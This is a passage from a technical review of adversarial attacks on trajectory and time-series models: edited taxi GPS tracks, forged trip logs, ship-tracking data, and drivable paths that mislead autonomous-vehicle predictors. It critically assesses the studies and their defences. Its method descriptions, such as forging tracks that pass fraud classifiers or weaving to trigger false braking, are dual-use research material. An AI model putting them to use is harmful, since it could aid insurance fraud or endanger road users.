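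Hu and colleagues leave the timestamps unchanged because they expect altering them to cause drastic jumps and unusual back-and-forth movement. That would happen if the changes were large or put points in the wrong order, but a small change could be hard to notice. Suppose a taxi drives at 36 km/h and records its position every 40 seconds, about the average interval in their data. Delaying one timestamp by 20 seconds makes the taxi seem to drive at 24 km/h and then 72 km/h, but the line on the map stays the same.

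In their experiments, Hu and colleagues set the limit in grid cells rather than as a fixed number of kilometres. They divided Shenzhen into cells of 0.01 degrees, about 1.1 by 1.0 kilometres, and each day into five-minute intervals. Each edited step could move only to a neighbouring cell. For a second model, they allowed moves of two cells.

A move to the next cell can be tiny if the taxi is already beside the border, but on average a taxi is about half a kilometre from any given border. To make the same edit in the original GPS log, an attacker would usually have to move a point by hundreds of metres. Moving one point 550 metres sideways raises the implied speed in the earlier example from 36 to about 61 km/h. Moving it 1.1 kilometres raises the speed to about 106 km/h, which the taxi would have to keep up in a straight line across the city, both out and back.

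Hu and colleagues say that the distance limit keeps the edits on roads close to the original points. They used a road map to prepare the data and removed unreachable cells, such as those in the sea, but the attack has no step that places an edited point on a road. The map contains 21,000 roads and the grid has 1,934 usable cells, an average of at least ten roads per cell, so a viewer who knows the cell cannot tell which street the taxi was on.

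### What the edits did

The main target was ST-SiameseNet, which compares two sets of tracks and scores their similarity from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 means "same driver". Each set contains five "seeking" tracks, recorded while a taxi driver looked for passengers, and five "serving" tracks, recorded with a passenger on board.

The attack altered only the seeking tracks of the second driver in each pair. This is a sensible way to hide edits because a taxi looking for customers has no fixed destination, so a strange turn is easier to explain.

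| Attack | Edited steps | Accuracy, known drivers | Accuracy, new drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.85% | 82.92% |
| FGSM | 118 | 57.59% | 47.93% |
| Iterative FGSM | 118 | 45.49% | 33.12% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L0) | 51 | 46.74% | 34.74% |
| ST-iFGSM, one step | 42 | 47.66% | 36.25% |
| ST-iFGSM, two steps | 35 | 46.67% | 34.85% |

The two-step version of ST-iFGSM turned at least 46% of the correct answers for known drivers into wrong ones. This was nearly as many as iterative FGSM, which made more than three times as many edits. Adding more steps to ST-iFGSM barely helped. With ten steps, it still edited 34 positions and took almost four times as long.

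But 35 edits is a lot for tracks this short. If FGSM's 118 edits cover nearly every step in the five seeking tracks, ST-iFGSM still moved about 30% of the steps, each by one cell. Random shifts to a similar share of points can do little harm. *MovSemCL* (2025) reports that its model for finding similar tracks still ranked the right match at or near the top after random shifts to between 10% and 50% of the points. The comparison is loose because the tasks and the sizes of the shifts differ.

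These accuracy figures also don't measure how often an impostor would get through. An uninsured driver needs the model to mistake two different drivers for the same one. In half of the test pairs, both samples came from the same driver, and an impostor gains nothing by making the model reject such a pair. Hu and colleagues report only overall accuracy, which combines both kinds of error.

The second target was an LSTM that identified which of four drivers had produced the tracks. ST-iFGSM cut its accuracy from 89.06% to 59.38% with 40 edits, compared with 145 for FGSM and 57 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The test set covered 16 days for each driver, and the percentages fit 57 of 64 cases correct before the attack and 38 after. FGSM and Carlini-Wagner left 39 correct, so this experiment is better evidence about the number of edits than about which attack is stronger.

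Hu and colleagues then retrained both models on altered tracks with the correct labels. This raised ST-SiameseNet's accuracy on known drivers under one-step ST-iFGSM from 47.66% to 76.18%, but lowered its accuracy on untouched tracks from 86.85% to 80.56% for known drivers and from 82.92% to 75.93% for new ones. (The abstract gives slightly different accuracies before retraining than the results section, 47.36% under attack and 86.25% on untouched data.)

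The improvement may partly reflect a weak test. The retrained model scored 80.96% on known drivers under the Carlini-Wagner attack, slightly higher than on untouched tracks. A new attack designed for the retrained model should have lowered its score at least a little. The researchers may have reused perturbations made for the old model, which would help explain the result. If so, the test doesn't show how well the retrained model would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

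### Is an edit within ordinary GPS error?

A small enough edit could pass for measurement error. Yang and colleagues recorded more than 500 GPS positions at one spot and estimated a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, which puts 99.7% of readings within 1.5 metres of their average. This estimate leaves out any gap between the average and the true position, and errors can be much larger between tall buildings. Still, 111 metres is 74 times the 1.5 metres, and half a grid cell is several hundred times the 1.5 metres.

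A classifier can detect added noise even when the noise is the right size. Yang and colleagues made some fake tracks by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres to real ones, and others from routes suggested by a navigation service. A classifier trained to separate fake tracks from real ones was right 98.9% of the time. Even if all its mistakes involved the noisy copies, it must have caught about 95% of those.

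One likely reason is that they drew the noise separately for each second, while real GPS error tends to drift slowly. Independent errors of 0.5 metres at both ends of a one-second step typically change the apparent speed by about 0.7 metres per second, half normal walking pace. The noise would be invisible on a street map, but it would make a plot of speed jagged.

An edit can also be too small. If someone submits an old track again as a new trip, the company may still have the original and notice that the two are nearly identical. Yang and colleagues walked the same 200-metre route 50 times and found that even repeat trips differed by a minimum amount. The minimum DTW distance was 1.2 for walking, 1.5 for cycling and 1.4 for driving, apparently per metre of route. Their attack on the classifier therefore includes the penalty

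max(D, 2m − D)

where D is the DTW distance from the old track and m is slightly more than the minimum for genuine repeat trips. The penalty is lowest when D equals m. If m is 1.5, distances of 1.0 and 2.0 both give a penalty of 2.0.

All the forgeries made this way fooled the target classifier, as did another set based on navigation routes. Three other classifiers caught only 3.3% to 7.6% of them. For this attack to succeed, a forgery must look like another trip along the same route and be distinguishable from the original track.

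### Ships and check-ins

The same distance can matter much less at sea than on a road. In *Testing Effects of Potential Adversary Manipulations of Ship-Tracking Data*, Rowe, Lipow and colleagues (2024) used a week of position reports from US coastal waters. They treated a ship as stationary if it had moved less than 0.001 degrees since its last report, although that distance would put a car on another street. Discarding these reports during data cleaning removed 71.4% of the records.

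The type of ship also affects what looks suspicious. Rowe and colleagues note that tugs often repeat routes quite precisely, ferries follow many parallel lines, and sailing boats leave jagged tracks because they zigzag against the wind. A jagged edit might therefore go unnoticed in a sailing boat's track but stand out in a ferry's.

One study tested classifiers of ship type by altering summary features, such as average speed and distance from port, instead of individual positions. To produce such a change, an attacker would have to edit the whole track consistently. For a ship averaging 6 knots, the study's smallest reduction in the speed feature amounts to about 1 knot over the entire track.

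Some models lost much of their accuracy, while a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, fell only from 100% to 99.7%. But Rowe and colleagues altered the same ships they had used for training, so the 100% may partly reflect memorisation. They also changed the features in fixed steps without searching for the most damaging combination. Their results are weak evidence that a random forest would resist an attack that searched for one.

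More recent work on vessels treats motion as the evidence that is hard to fake. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) considers an uncrewed boat with patches printed on its hull so that it is misclassified as a harmless vessel in camera images. The proposed defence compares the camera-based classification with the boat's speed and approach, measured by radar. The attacker can choose how the boat moves but can't edit the radar measurements.

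Each entry in a check-in history names a place, so a small change in latitude has no meaning. *GHOST* (2026) replaces some places with others before a company publishes the data, so that models trained on it predict people's next destinations poorly. It uses a language model of trajectories to choose replacements that fit the rest of the history. The altered history is meant to look plausible on its own, but anyone with the original could see which places were replaced.

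### Has anyone tested this on people?

No study seems to have tested whether people notice the edits that attacks on transport-mode or driver classifiers make to GPS logs. *AdvDO* (2022) includes a human study of altered driving paths, but those are the paths of nearby vehicles, which a self-driving car uses to predict where the vehicles will go next.

For stored tracks, researchers define "imperceptible" using substitutes for human judgement. Hu and colleagues define it by how many points are edited and how far each may move, so their attack meets the definition by design. Qiu and colleagues rely on dynamic time warping (DTW). Rowe and colleagues write that large changes "are easily noticeable on data inspection", which is plausible, but they don't test how large a change has to be before people notice it.

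An insurance examiner could compare the track with the insured driver's earlier trips, zoom in on a strange turn, or calculate the speed between two points, but would have no reason to count edited points. ST-iFGSM's edits might go unnoticed on a city-wide map of grid cells, where taxis move between neighbouring cells all the time. If the attacker has to write them back into a log that records a position every 40 seconds, many would become detours of several hundred metres that begin and end within 80 seconds.

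## What counts as invisible when a vehicle must drive the altered path?

An automated car continually predicts the paths of nearby vehicles over the next few seconds by feeding their recent positions to a neural network, and it plans its own driving around those predictions. An attacker in a nearby vehicle can drive slightly differently so that the network predicts the wrong path. Unlike someone who edits a stored GPS record, this attacker has to drive through every altered point, so the altered path must be physically possible.

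### How a small offset becomes a huge acceleration

Three positions in a row give an estimate of acceleration:

a = (pₜ₊₁ − 2pₜ + pₜ₋₁) / Δt²

where Δt is the time between samples. Suppose a car drives straight along its lane, and sensors record its position ten times per second. If an attack shifts the positions alternately 0.2 metres left and 0.2 metres right, the top of the fraction is 0.8 metres. Dividing by 0.1² gives 80 m/s², about eight times the acceleration of gravity, which no ordinary car can reach.

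A smooth weave of the same size is easy to drive. A sine wave with amplitude A and period P needs a peak acceleration of A(2π/P)², which is about 0.5 m/s² for an amplitude of 0.2 metres and a period of 4 seconds. The sine and the zigzag both satisfy the same L∞ bound of 0.2 metres. The sine would also score better on the smoothness measures used for heartbeats, but those measures rest on an assumption about what people notice, whereas here the zigzag is physically impossible to drive.

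Slower sampling can hide the problem. Many attack studies use data with only two positions per second, and at that rate the formula gives the same zigzag an acceleration of 3.2 m/s², which a car could manage. But the samples leave out the motion between them, and a car that kept weaving from one side to the other every half second would need at least 6.4 m/s².

### Limits taken from ordinary driving

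In *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang and colleagues presented what they call the first attack on trajectory predictors to consider real-world constraints. For each dataset, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of the vehicles' speed, their forward and sideways acceleration, and the rate at which each acceleration changed. On an altered path, each of these values had to stay within three standard deviations of its mean. If a perturbation broke a limit, they scaled the whole perturbation down until it complied.

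They also limit each position's shift to one metre. A car 1.7 metres wide in the centre of a 3.7-metre lane has a metre to spare on each side, so it would stay in its lane.

The motion limits were based on recorded data and varied widely between datasets. Forward acceleration could reach only 1.5 m/s² in NGSIM, a highway dataset, and 2.6 m/s² in nuScenes, an urban one. In Apolloscape, another urban dataset, it could reach 9.9 m/s², which is more than most cars can achieve, so limits based on recorded data can still be unrealistic if the recordings are.

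Zhang and colleagues attacked three models on the three datasets. The average displacement error, which is the mean distance between the predicted and true future positions, rose by 167%, and the error at the last predicted position rose by 150%. In 62% of the attacks, the predicted path shifted by more than half a lane's width on average. Tightening the cap weakened the attack but did not stop it. On Apolloscape, the average error rose by 239% with the one-metre cap and by 86% with a cap of 0.2 metres.

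In one scene, a vehicle beside the automated car stayed within half a metre of its original path. The model predicted that this vehicle would change lanes, and the planning rules required the automated car to brake at 12 m/s², beyond the software's normal maximum. Zhang and colleagues also made Baidu's Apollo driving software brake for a false lane change in a simulator.

The attacker has to work out the path before the surrounding traffic has moved. Zhang and colleagues tested the attack under this constraint by replacing the other vehicles' true movements with predictions, and it kept 95% of its effect.

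They then trained the models on randomly perturbed paths and smoothed the paths in both training and testing. This reduced the error under attack by 28% according to the paper's introduction, or 26% according to its results section. It also raised the error on normal paths by 11%.

The altered paths often switched between speeding up and slowing down. Zhang and colleagues describe this as rare in normal driving, so the paths might still look suspicious.

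### SA-Attack: rebuilding the path

Yin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SA-Attack*, rebuild the altered path instead of shrinking it until it fits the limits. Their method has four steps:

1. Run PGD from 20 random starting points to find a path that badly misleads the predictor. Each position can move by up to a metre, with no limits on motion.
2. Attach the vehicle's real positions just before and just after the altered stretch, so that the ends join smoothly.
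3. Simulate a vehicle that chases this path. It looks ahead by the distance it would cover in two seconds and steers towards the path there, with a limit on how quickly the steering can change.
4. Move the simulated vehicle forward 0.2 metres and repeat step 3 until it reaches the end. Then sample its positions and use them as the altered path.

The chasing method is called pure pursuit. If the target lies a distance s to the side and d is the look-ahead distance, the desired curvature is

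κ = 2s / d²

Curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the turn. At 10 metres per second, the vehicle's look-ahead distance is 20 metres. If the path at that distance is half a metre to the side, the curvature is 0.0025 per metre, a gentle bend with a radius of 400 metres. The sideways acceleration is v²κ, or 0.25 m/s². At 20 metres per second, the look-ahead distance doubles, so the sideways acceleration stays the same for the same offset. This is how the method adapts to different speeds. The simulated vehicle can't follow a sharp zigzag, so its path is smoother than the altered one.

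Yin and colleagues report that none of SA-Attack's paths needed an acceleration above 1.8 m/s². About 10% of the paths from their version of the 2022 attack needed more than 6 m/s², roughly the most they expect of an ordinary car. SA-Attack still increased the average prediction error by 120%. But these datasets record only two positions per second, so the calculated accelerations could miss brief, sharper movements.

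### Can the vehicle still make its original turn?

Suppose an attacker plans to turn left across the path of an automated car and wants the car to predict that the attacker will go straight. If the altered approach leaves the attacker too far over or moving too fast to turn, the attacker really will go straight. The prediction is then correct, but a researcher who compares it with the original left turn will count it as a large error. This is equivalent to a perturbation that changes a heartbeat's true class.

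Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) address this by altering the vehicle's future as well as its past. Like *AdvDO*, their method does not move the recorded positions directly. It changes the acceleration a and curvature κ at each step, and a simple vehicle model calculates the resulting speed v and heading θ:

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + aₜΔt

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + vₜκₜΔt

The vehicle then moves forward in the direction of its new heading. The attack can change the acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and the curvature by at most 0.05 per metre. The total curvature cannot exceed 0.2 per metre, so the turning radius is at least five metres. These limits suit a slow turn at a junction but would be too loose on a fast road. At 15 metres per second, a turn with a five-metre radius would need a sideways acceleration of 45 m/s².

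To keep the manoeuvre intact, the attack also adds a penalty of −ln(0.9 − d), where d is the distance in metres from the original path. The penalty is 0.2 at 0.1 metres, 4.6 at 0.89 metres and infinite at 0.9 metres. For past positions, the main version measures d from the vehicle's original position at the same moment. For future positions, it measures d from the nearest point on the original path, so the vehicle may arrive early or late but still has to make the turn.

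Schumann and colleagues tested this on 1,024 left turns by 16 people in a driving simulator, sampled ten times per second. The model, Trajectron++, used 1.2 seconds of driving to predict the next 1.2 seconds. The table shows averages for attacks designed to maximise the average prediction error.

| What the attack alters | Prediction error | Largest shift in the past path | Average acceleration |
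|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 m | – | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions, without motion limits | 4.05 m | 0.77 m | 53 m/s² |
| Positions, with limits from the data | 3.07 m | 0.71 m | 49 m/s² |
| Acceleration and curvature, past only | 1.03 m | 0.84 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Acceleration and curvature, past and future | 0.25 m | 0.15 m | 0.9 m/s² |

Most of the older attacks' effect came from motion that no vehicle could produce. Requiring a drivable path reduced the error from about four metres to one, and requiring the original turn to remain possible reduced it further, to a quarter of a metre. The limits from the 2022 method hardly helped here. Schumann and colleagues think this is mainly because that method limits only the final motion, not how much the attack changes it. The recordings also included collisions with extreme accelerations, which made the limits loose.

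The last row may even overstate the predictor's error, because the formula compares the prediction with the original future path, and the altered vehicle's future path is slightly different.

Schumann and colleagues also tried a more dangerous attack, in which the vehicle steers into the automated car while the predictor forecasts an ordinary turn. About 72% of the altered futures ended in a collision, even though the maximum displacement of the past path averaged only 5 to 7 centimetres. But the vehicle swerved mostly after the prediction, and the predictor could hardly have predicted that from a nearly unchanged past. The result is therefore better evidence of the limits of prediction than of the power of small perturbations.

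The effect of a feasible attack also varies greatly between models. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of attack to recordings of German roundabouts. With shifts of at most 0.25 metres, Trajectron++'s average error rose from 0.12 to 4.99 metres, while that of a second model, ADAPT, rose only from 0.54 to 0.66 metres. The small error in the left-turn tests therefore doesn't mean that feasible attacks are generally harmless.

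### DTP-Attack: walking along the decision boundary

All these attacks can use the predictor's gradients. DTP-Attack, which Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DTP-Attack*, published in March 2026, needs only a yes-or-no answer to whether an altered path causes the desired mistake. It resembles the Boundary Attack on time-series classifiers:

1. Try random paths near the original until one causes the mistake.
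2. Move that path towards the original, but not so far that the mistake disappears.
3. Take a random step sideways, at right angles to the line back to the original. If the mistake disappears, try again with a step 5% shorter.
4. Take a step towards the original. If the mistake disappears, shorten the step by 10% and try again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the steps become tiny or the attack reaches 1,000 rounds.

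"Sideways" here refers to the space of all possible paths, not to the road. These steps let the attack slide along the boundary between success and failure and find places where the boundary comes closer to the original. In one example, the difference from the original fell from 9.48 to 1.20 after 24 queries and to 0.29 after 2,007. (The paper's stated budget for each scene is 1,000 queries.)

To decide whether the predictor has misread the manoeuvre, Li and colleagues calculate

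shift = average of (predicted position − true position) · u

over all the predicted steps, where u is an arrow of length 1 pointing left, right, forwards or backwards relative to the vehicle's true direction. A shift of more than 2 metres to the left counts as a false left turn or lane change. A shift of more than 3 metres forwards counts as false acceleration.

The tests covered 100 scenes for each combination of model and dataset. The attack succeeded in 76% to 81% of cases against Grip++ and the version of Trajectron++ that has no road map. The success rate was 41% against Trajectron++ with a map, which gives the predictor information that the attacker can't change by driving differently.

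Li and colleagues summarise these as successes with perturbations below 0.45 metres. The sizes they list, from 0.12 to 0.45, come from separate attacks that aimed to increase the position error. These sizes are mean squared errors, although the paper gives them in metres. If they are averages of squared distances, a value of 0.45 means a typical shift of about 0.67 metres. Either way, an average does not limit the largest shift on the path.

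The search sets no limits on motion. The 0.2-metre zigzag shows that a path can stay close to the original and still be unrealistic, although Li and colleagues argue that closeness keeps it realistic. They did check the finished paths against a vehicle model and counted only those that passed. The average shift in the predictions was just above the threshold in every test. If those averages include every scene, most of the failures were probably paths that fooled the predictor but failed the check.

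The attack uses only yes-or-no answers, but to get each one the attacker has to see the predicted positions and compare them with the vehicle's true future. Nobody can drive hundreds of versions of the same two seconds on a road, so an attacker would have to run the search beforehand on the same model or a copy. Paths developed on a copy can still work, but Zhang and colleagues found that paths designed for other models produced only about 16% of the original error on Trajectron++.

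### A wrong position is not always a wrong manoeuvre

A predictor can make a large position error and still get the manoeuvre right. If it places a car five metres too far along its lane, it gets the speed wrong but still correctly predicts that the car will go straight. A smaller sideways error can put the predicted car in another lane and make the automated car brake.

Some models classify manoeuvres directly. Their output is a label, so attack success rate has its usual meaning. *A Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Methods for Lane Change Intention Recognition* (2023) compares models that use a vehicle's trajectory to recognise whether its driver intends to change lanes. *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) adds three manoeuvre labels to a position predictor: going forward, moving or turning left,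 and moving or turning right.

DTP-Attack counts an "intention misclassification" when the position error passes a threshold. The two-metre threshold is reasonable for lane changes, since Li and colleagues put urban lanes at under four metres wide. The three-metre threshold is much weaker evidence that the model predicted the wrong manoeuvre. On nuScenes, where the models predict six seconds ahead, an average shift of three metres could mean only that the model predicts the car will drive about 3 km/h faster. A false slowdown can take an even smaller change, because the positions predicted by Trajectron++ without a map already lagged 1.3 metres behind the true ones before any attack. Li and colleagues give a single success rate for each model and dataset, so the share of false lane changes could be higher or lower than 41% to 81%.

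### Would anyone notice half a metre?

On the road, an altered path counts as invisible if the driving looks plausible on its own. The pair test makes little sense here, because nobody sees the path that the attacker would otherwise have driven.

A driver 20 metres behind could easily see a car move half a metre to the side, since the shift covers about 1.4 degrees of their view, nearly three times the width of the full moon. But the car would still be in its lane, and the driver might think the person ahead was tired or looking at a phone. The speed of the drift probably matters more than its size. A sinusoidal drift with a half-metre amplitude and a 4-second period needs a peak sideways acceleration of 1.2 m/s², while one with an 8-second period needs only 0.3 m/s².

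UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, gives a rough idea of how quickly sideways movement should become obvious. One condition in its rule on vehicles that cut in, as reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, is that their sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The 0.2-metre sine moves up to 18 centimetres from the centre of its path in that time. However, the requirement is for automated systems and doesn't show that a person would notice 18 centimetres.

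A passenger in the attacking vehicle would feel its acceleration, not its distance from the original path. In the simulator tests, the most constrained attack raised the average acceleration from 0.5 to 0.9 m/s², which could pass for slightly clumsy driving. Passengers in the automated car might miss the other vehicle's drift, but they would notice if their own car braked hard because of it.

In an overhead plot that covers 100 metres in 1,000 pixels, a sideways shift of half a metre is 5 pixels. A viewer can easily see the shift if the original path is plotted beside the altered one, but without the original, the altered path doesn't look obviously wrong. As with GPS tracks, a shift of half a metre forwards or backwards would show up only in a plot of speed or acceleration.

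Of the attacks in this section, only AdvDO includes a human study, so there is very little evidence about what people notice. Jiao and colleagues write that their original and altered paths "look very close to human eyes", and Li and colleagues call their changes "barely perceptible", but both are judging their own results. In tests with animated skeletons, larger but smoother movements looked more natural. This suggests that a slow half-metre drift could attract less attention than a quick 10-centimetre twitch, but nobody seems to have tested this with cars. The caps of 0.9 and 1 metre are based on the width of a lane, not on how far ordinary drivers wander within it.

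## Do automatic checks and defences catch what people miss?

Nobody looks at most sensor data. A wearable monitor that takes 300 ECG samples per second produces about 26 million a day, and a printout at the usual paper speed would be more than two kilometres long. An attacker therefore often has to get past a program first, and may never have to get past a person. Programs can detect changes far too small to see on a plot, but they miss some that anyone would notice.

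### Turning a series into a picture

In 2023, Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar, in *Recurrence-based Disentanglement for Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Timeseries Classifiers*, presented a detector that learns only from untouched series, so its users don't need any examples of attacks. It works as follows:

1. Convert the series into a square grid, called a recurrence plot, in which the cell in row t and column u holds |xₜ − xᵤ|. A 96-sample heartbeat gives 9,216 cells, and changing one sample alters 190 of them.
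2. Treat the grid as a grey image and make two more versions of it with standard image filters, one that suppresses small marks and one that amplifies them. Perturbations tend to show up as small local marks, so the filters should affect an altered series more than an untouched one.
3. In all three images, subtract the local average from each cell and divide by the local contrast plus 1.
4. Fit a bell-like curve to the values in each image. Two numbers describe each curve, which makes six in total.
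5. Train a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the six numbers of normal series, and flag any series that falls outside it.

They tested the detector on 85 UCR datasets, using the FGSM and BIM perturbations from the 2019 study by Ismail Fawaz and colleagues, and later PGD and a version of BIM with momentum. It ranked above random guessing and a detector from 2020 that measures how complex and chaotic a series is. The 2020 detector had reached accuracies of up to 97%, but it failed to produce usable measurements on 13 datasets. The new detector worked on all 85 and was 3.65 times faster on average, although slower on the longest series because its grid grows with the square of the series length.

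These results rank detectors, so they don't show how often the detector was right. Half or two-thirds of the test series were altered, a far higher share than a real system would receive. The boundary is also set so that about a tenth of normal series count as outliers. If one recording in 1,000 were altered, and the detector caught 90% of altered recordings but also flagged 10% of normal ones, it would raise about 100 false alarms for every altered recording. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

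Noisy sensors could add to the false alarms. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar added random noise to two datasets, at about a tenth of the signal's amplitude, and found that the noisy series formed a group separate from both the untouched and the adversarial ones. They take this as evidence that their method can tell noise from an attack. But the one-class SVM is trained only on untouched series, so it would probably flag the noisy ones too.

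### How much the detectors caught

Pialla and colleagues, who introduced the smooth gradient method (SGM), trained a small convolutional network to tell altered series from originals. Unlike the recurrence-plot detector, it learned from examples of both. Half of the series in each dataset were altered, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The network was most accurate on BIM's perturbations, at almost 62%, and least accurate on SGM's. For an unbiased detector, 62% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 0.6.

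For comparison, the clinicians in the study by Han and colleagues had a d′ of 2.33 for PGD, an attack very similar to BIM. The comparison is rough because the clinicians, unlike the network, saw the original beside the altered copy, and the datasets were different. Still, it gives no reason to assume that a program will find jagged perturbations better than a person.

Wang and colleagues tested TSFool, their attack that blends real series of the same class, against four general anomaly detectors: a one-class SVM, an isolation forest (which measures how easily random cuts separate a series from the rest), a local outlier factor (which compares how crowded the data are around a series and around its neighbours), and an LSTM. The table shows recall, the percentage of altered series that each detector flagged, averaged over ten datasets.

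| Attack | One-class SVM | Isolation forest | Local outlier factor | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 49 | 54 | 70 | 71 |
| HopSkipJump | 16 | 11 | 23 | 51 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 13 | 12 | 7 | 34 |
| TSFool | 10 | 8 | 13 | 32 |

Three of the four detectors had their lowest recall on TSFool. But TSFool's perturbations were only about a fifth the size of PGD's, which may explain much of the gap between the two. The Carlini-Wagner attack's perturbations were about as small as TSFool's, and it was nearly as hard to detect. Size can't explain all the differences between attacks, because HopSkipJump's perturbations were slightly smaller than TSFool's and the detectors caught more of them.

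Most of the alarms were false. At most 28% of the items a detector flagged had been altered for PGD, and only 3% to 7% for TSFool. A detector that flags a random 10% of items also has a recall of 10%, so the one-class SVM and the isolation forest may have done no better than chance against TSFool.

### Changes that only one of them notices

Raising one of the 96 values of a z-normalised heartbeat by 0.001 moves the line on a 300-pixel plot by a twentieth of a pixel, which no viewer could see. But it also shifts the mean from 0 to about 0.00001, which a program can detect by adding up the values if the file stores enough decimal places. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* proves that such changes exist however small the perturbation budget is.

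Automatic checks can also miss changes that people see. Anyone who knows what a heartbeat looks like will notice if it is upside down. But inverting it doesn't change the absolute difference between any two samples, so the recurrence plot is identical and a detector that uses only this plot can't detect the change. It would also miss a constant offset, as would a person viewing a plot whose axes adjust automatically.

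In the TSFool experiments, two of the four detectors missed about half of the time series that PGD had altered across the ten datasets, although Wang and colleagues describe PGD's distortion as obvious in the ECG200 example they plot.

Checks like these work best against attackers who don't know about them. An attacker who knows about a check can make the altered series pass it, as Chen and colleagues did when they kept their ECGs at mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Abdu-Aguye and Nandakumar assumed an attacker unaware of their detector and left informed attackers to future work.

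### Training on altered series

Adversarial training is meant to make the classifier give the right answer even if nobody detects the perturbation. Pialla and colleagues doubled each UCR training set by adding an SGM version of every series with its correct label. SGM's success rate then fell on 122 of the 128 datasets and stayed the same on the other six. On 72 datasets, the attack no longer changed any labels. The researchers suggest that smooth perturbations are both hard to see and easy to defend against because the altered series stay close to the originals.

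This is a strong result against SGM, but SGM is the only attack in the test. The test doesn't show whether the defence works against jagged perturbations or against SGM with different settings. The settings may matter, because weakening the penalty on the perturbation's size made SGM succeed more often in tests on two datasets without the defence. A success rate of zero can also mean that the attack has stopped working well, as iFGSM did against the LSTM on PowerCons.

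### RobTC: repairing the internal representation

For GPS tracks, Jia and colleagues designed a defence called RobTC that tries to undo a perturbation's effect inside the classifier. They train two networks together. One receives the original track, compresses it into a short list of numbers and rebuilds the track from that list. The other receives an altered version of the same track, compresses it in the same way and classifies it. Training minimises

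reconstruction error + a · (gap between the two compressed versions) + b · (classification error)

where a and b set the balance. After training, they discard the first network and use only the second. The table shows its accuracy on GeoLife, a dataset of tracks by bike, bus, car, train and on foot, beside that of an ordinary recurrent network, the GRU (gated recurrent unit). The attacker has each model's own gradients.

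| Attack | GRU without defence | RobTC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| FGSM | 20.9% | 71.3% |
| Iterative FGSM | 7.2% | 73.4% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 4.4% | 69.2% |

RobTC lost almost no accuracy on untouched tracks, whereas a driver-identification model lost about six percentage points after retraining against ST-iFGSM. Three models that Jia and colleagues trained on altered tracks scored 79% to 82% on untouched tracks and 64% to 72% under attack. RobTC scored 69% to 78% against the same attacks.

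Iterative FGSM did far more damage than FGSM to the undefended network but less than FGSM to RobTC, which is a warning sign. An attack that can recompute the gradient and correct its course should not do worse than one that can't, so RobTC's gradient may be a poor guide for the attacker. The iterative attacks also took only two steps. A longer attack, or one that doesn't rely on this gradient, might lower the 69% considerably. Some test tracks may also have appeared in training, because GeoLife has about 8,000 labelled segments and the paper uses all 8,000 to train one of the comparison models, then tests on 2,000.

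In a comparison between RobTC and defences that clean the track first, the size of the change left in a track was evidently a poor guide to how much harm it did. One of these defences tried to restore the coordinates themselves. Its cleaned tracks were closest to the originals, at a distance of 0.016, but the classifier got only 44.6% of them right. RobTC's rebuilt tracks were more than twice as far from the originals, at 0.037, yet its accuracy was 67.3%.

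These distances also help explain the study's puzzling ε of 16 on coordinates scaled from 0 to 1. Without a defence, the altered tracks were 0.053 from the originals at ε = 16 and 0.019 at ε = 4. Those values are fairly close to 16/255 (0.063) and 4/255 (0.016), so the unit may be left over from work on images, where brightness runs from 0 to 255. If this reading is right, RobTC's main tests used perturbations that anyone could see on a street map, since 16/255 of a map 50 kilometres wide is about three kilometres.

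### Perturbations that the instrument could produce

In the crystal collimator study at CERN, unlike the others, nobody is trying to deceive the classifier. The Large Hadron Collider uses bent crystals to steer stray particles out of the beam and into an absorber. This works only if each crystal sits at exactly the right angle. To find that angle, a motor rotates the crystal while two sensors record radiation, and the classifier uses the latest stretch of both signals to determine whether the crystal is steering particles properly. A false positive can stop the search at a poor angle, and a false negative wastes scarce beam time on another scan.

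*Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* therefore combines its two noise budgets in one formula. In units of each sensor's standard deviation, the change at time t in sensor c is

0.10 · uₜ + 0.02 · vₜ,c

where u and v can take any values between −1 and 1. Both sensors share u, the effect of the beam, while each has its own noise v. Either sensor can move by up to 0.12, but their shifts can never differ by more than 0.04. An ordinary L∞ bound of 0.12 would let one sensor go up by 0.12 while the other went down by 0.12, which beam fluctuations wouldn't cause.

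The researchers built the preprocessing into the attack, so that the gradient accounts for the normalisation and for the zeros that pad out short windows. This attack failed on 83.8% of the test windows. Without the preprocessing built in, the attack could alter the padding and appeared to fail on only 71.6%, which made the classifier look weaker than it was. Once the researchers threw out the invalid successes, that attack had failed on 91.9%, which made the classifier look stronger than it was.

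They then continued training the classifier on PGD examples, recalculating them as the model changed. The first row of the table shows accuracy on the 296 test windows, and the other rows show the share of windows whose label the attack did not change.

| Budget (shared / own noise) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 93.9% | 94.3% |
| 0.05 / 0.01 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.10 / 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
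| 0.20 / 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

The defence's gain on untouched data is only one window, whereas smoothing and retraining path predictors raised their normal error by 11%. At the budget based on the real sensors, the attack still changed the label of about 41 windows. The paper concludes that fully automatic alignment remains difficult.

One safeguard is to ignore any label that lasts for only one window. The researchers therefore searched for a single perturbation that would fool the classifier over a run of overlapping windows. On the one recording they tried, it changed the label from "channeling" (the correct alignment) to "partial well" (a weaker and undesirable effect) throughout the stretch they targeted, so a check for consistent labels would have accepted the wrong answer.

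### What a certificate proves

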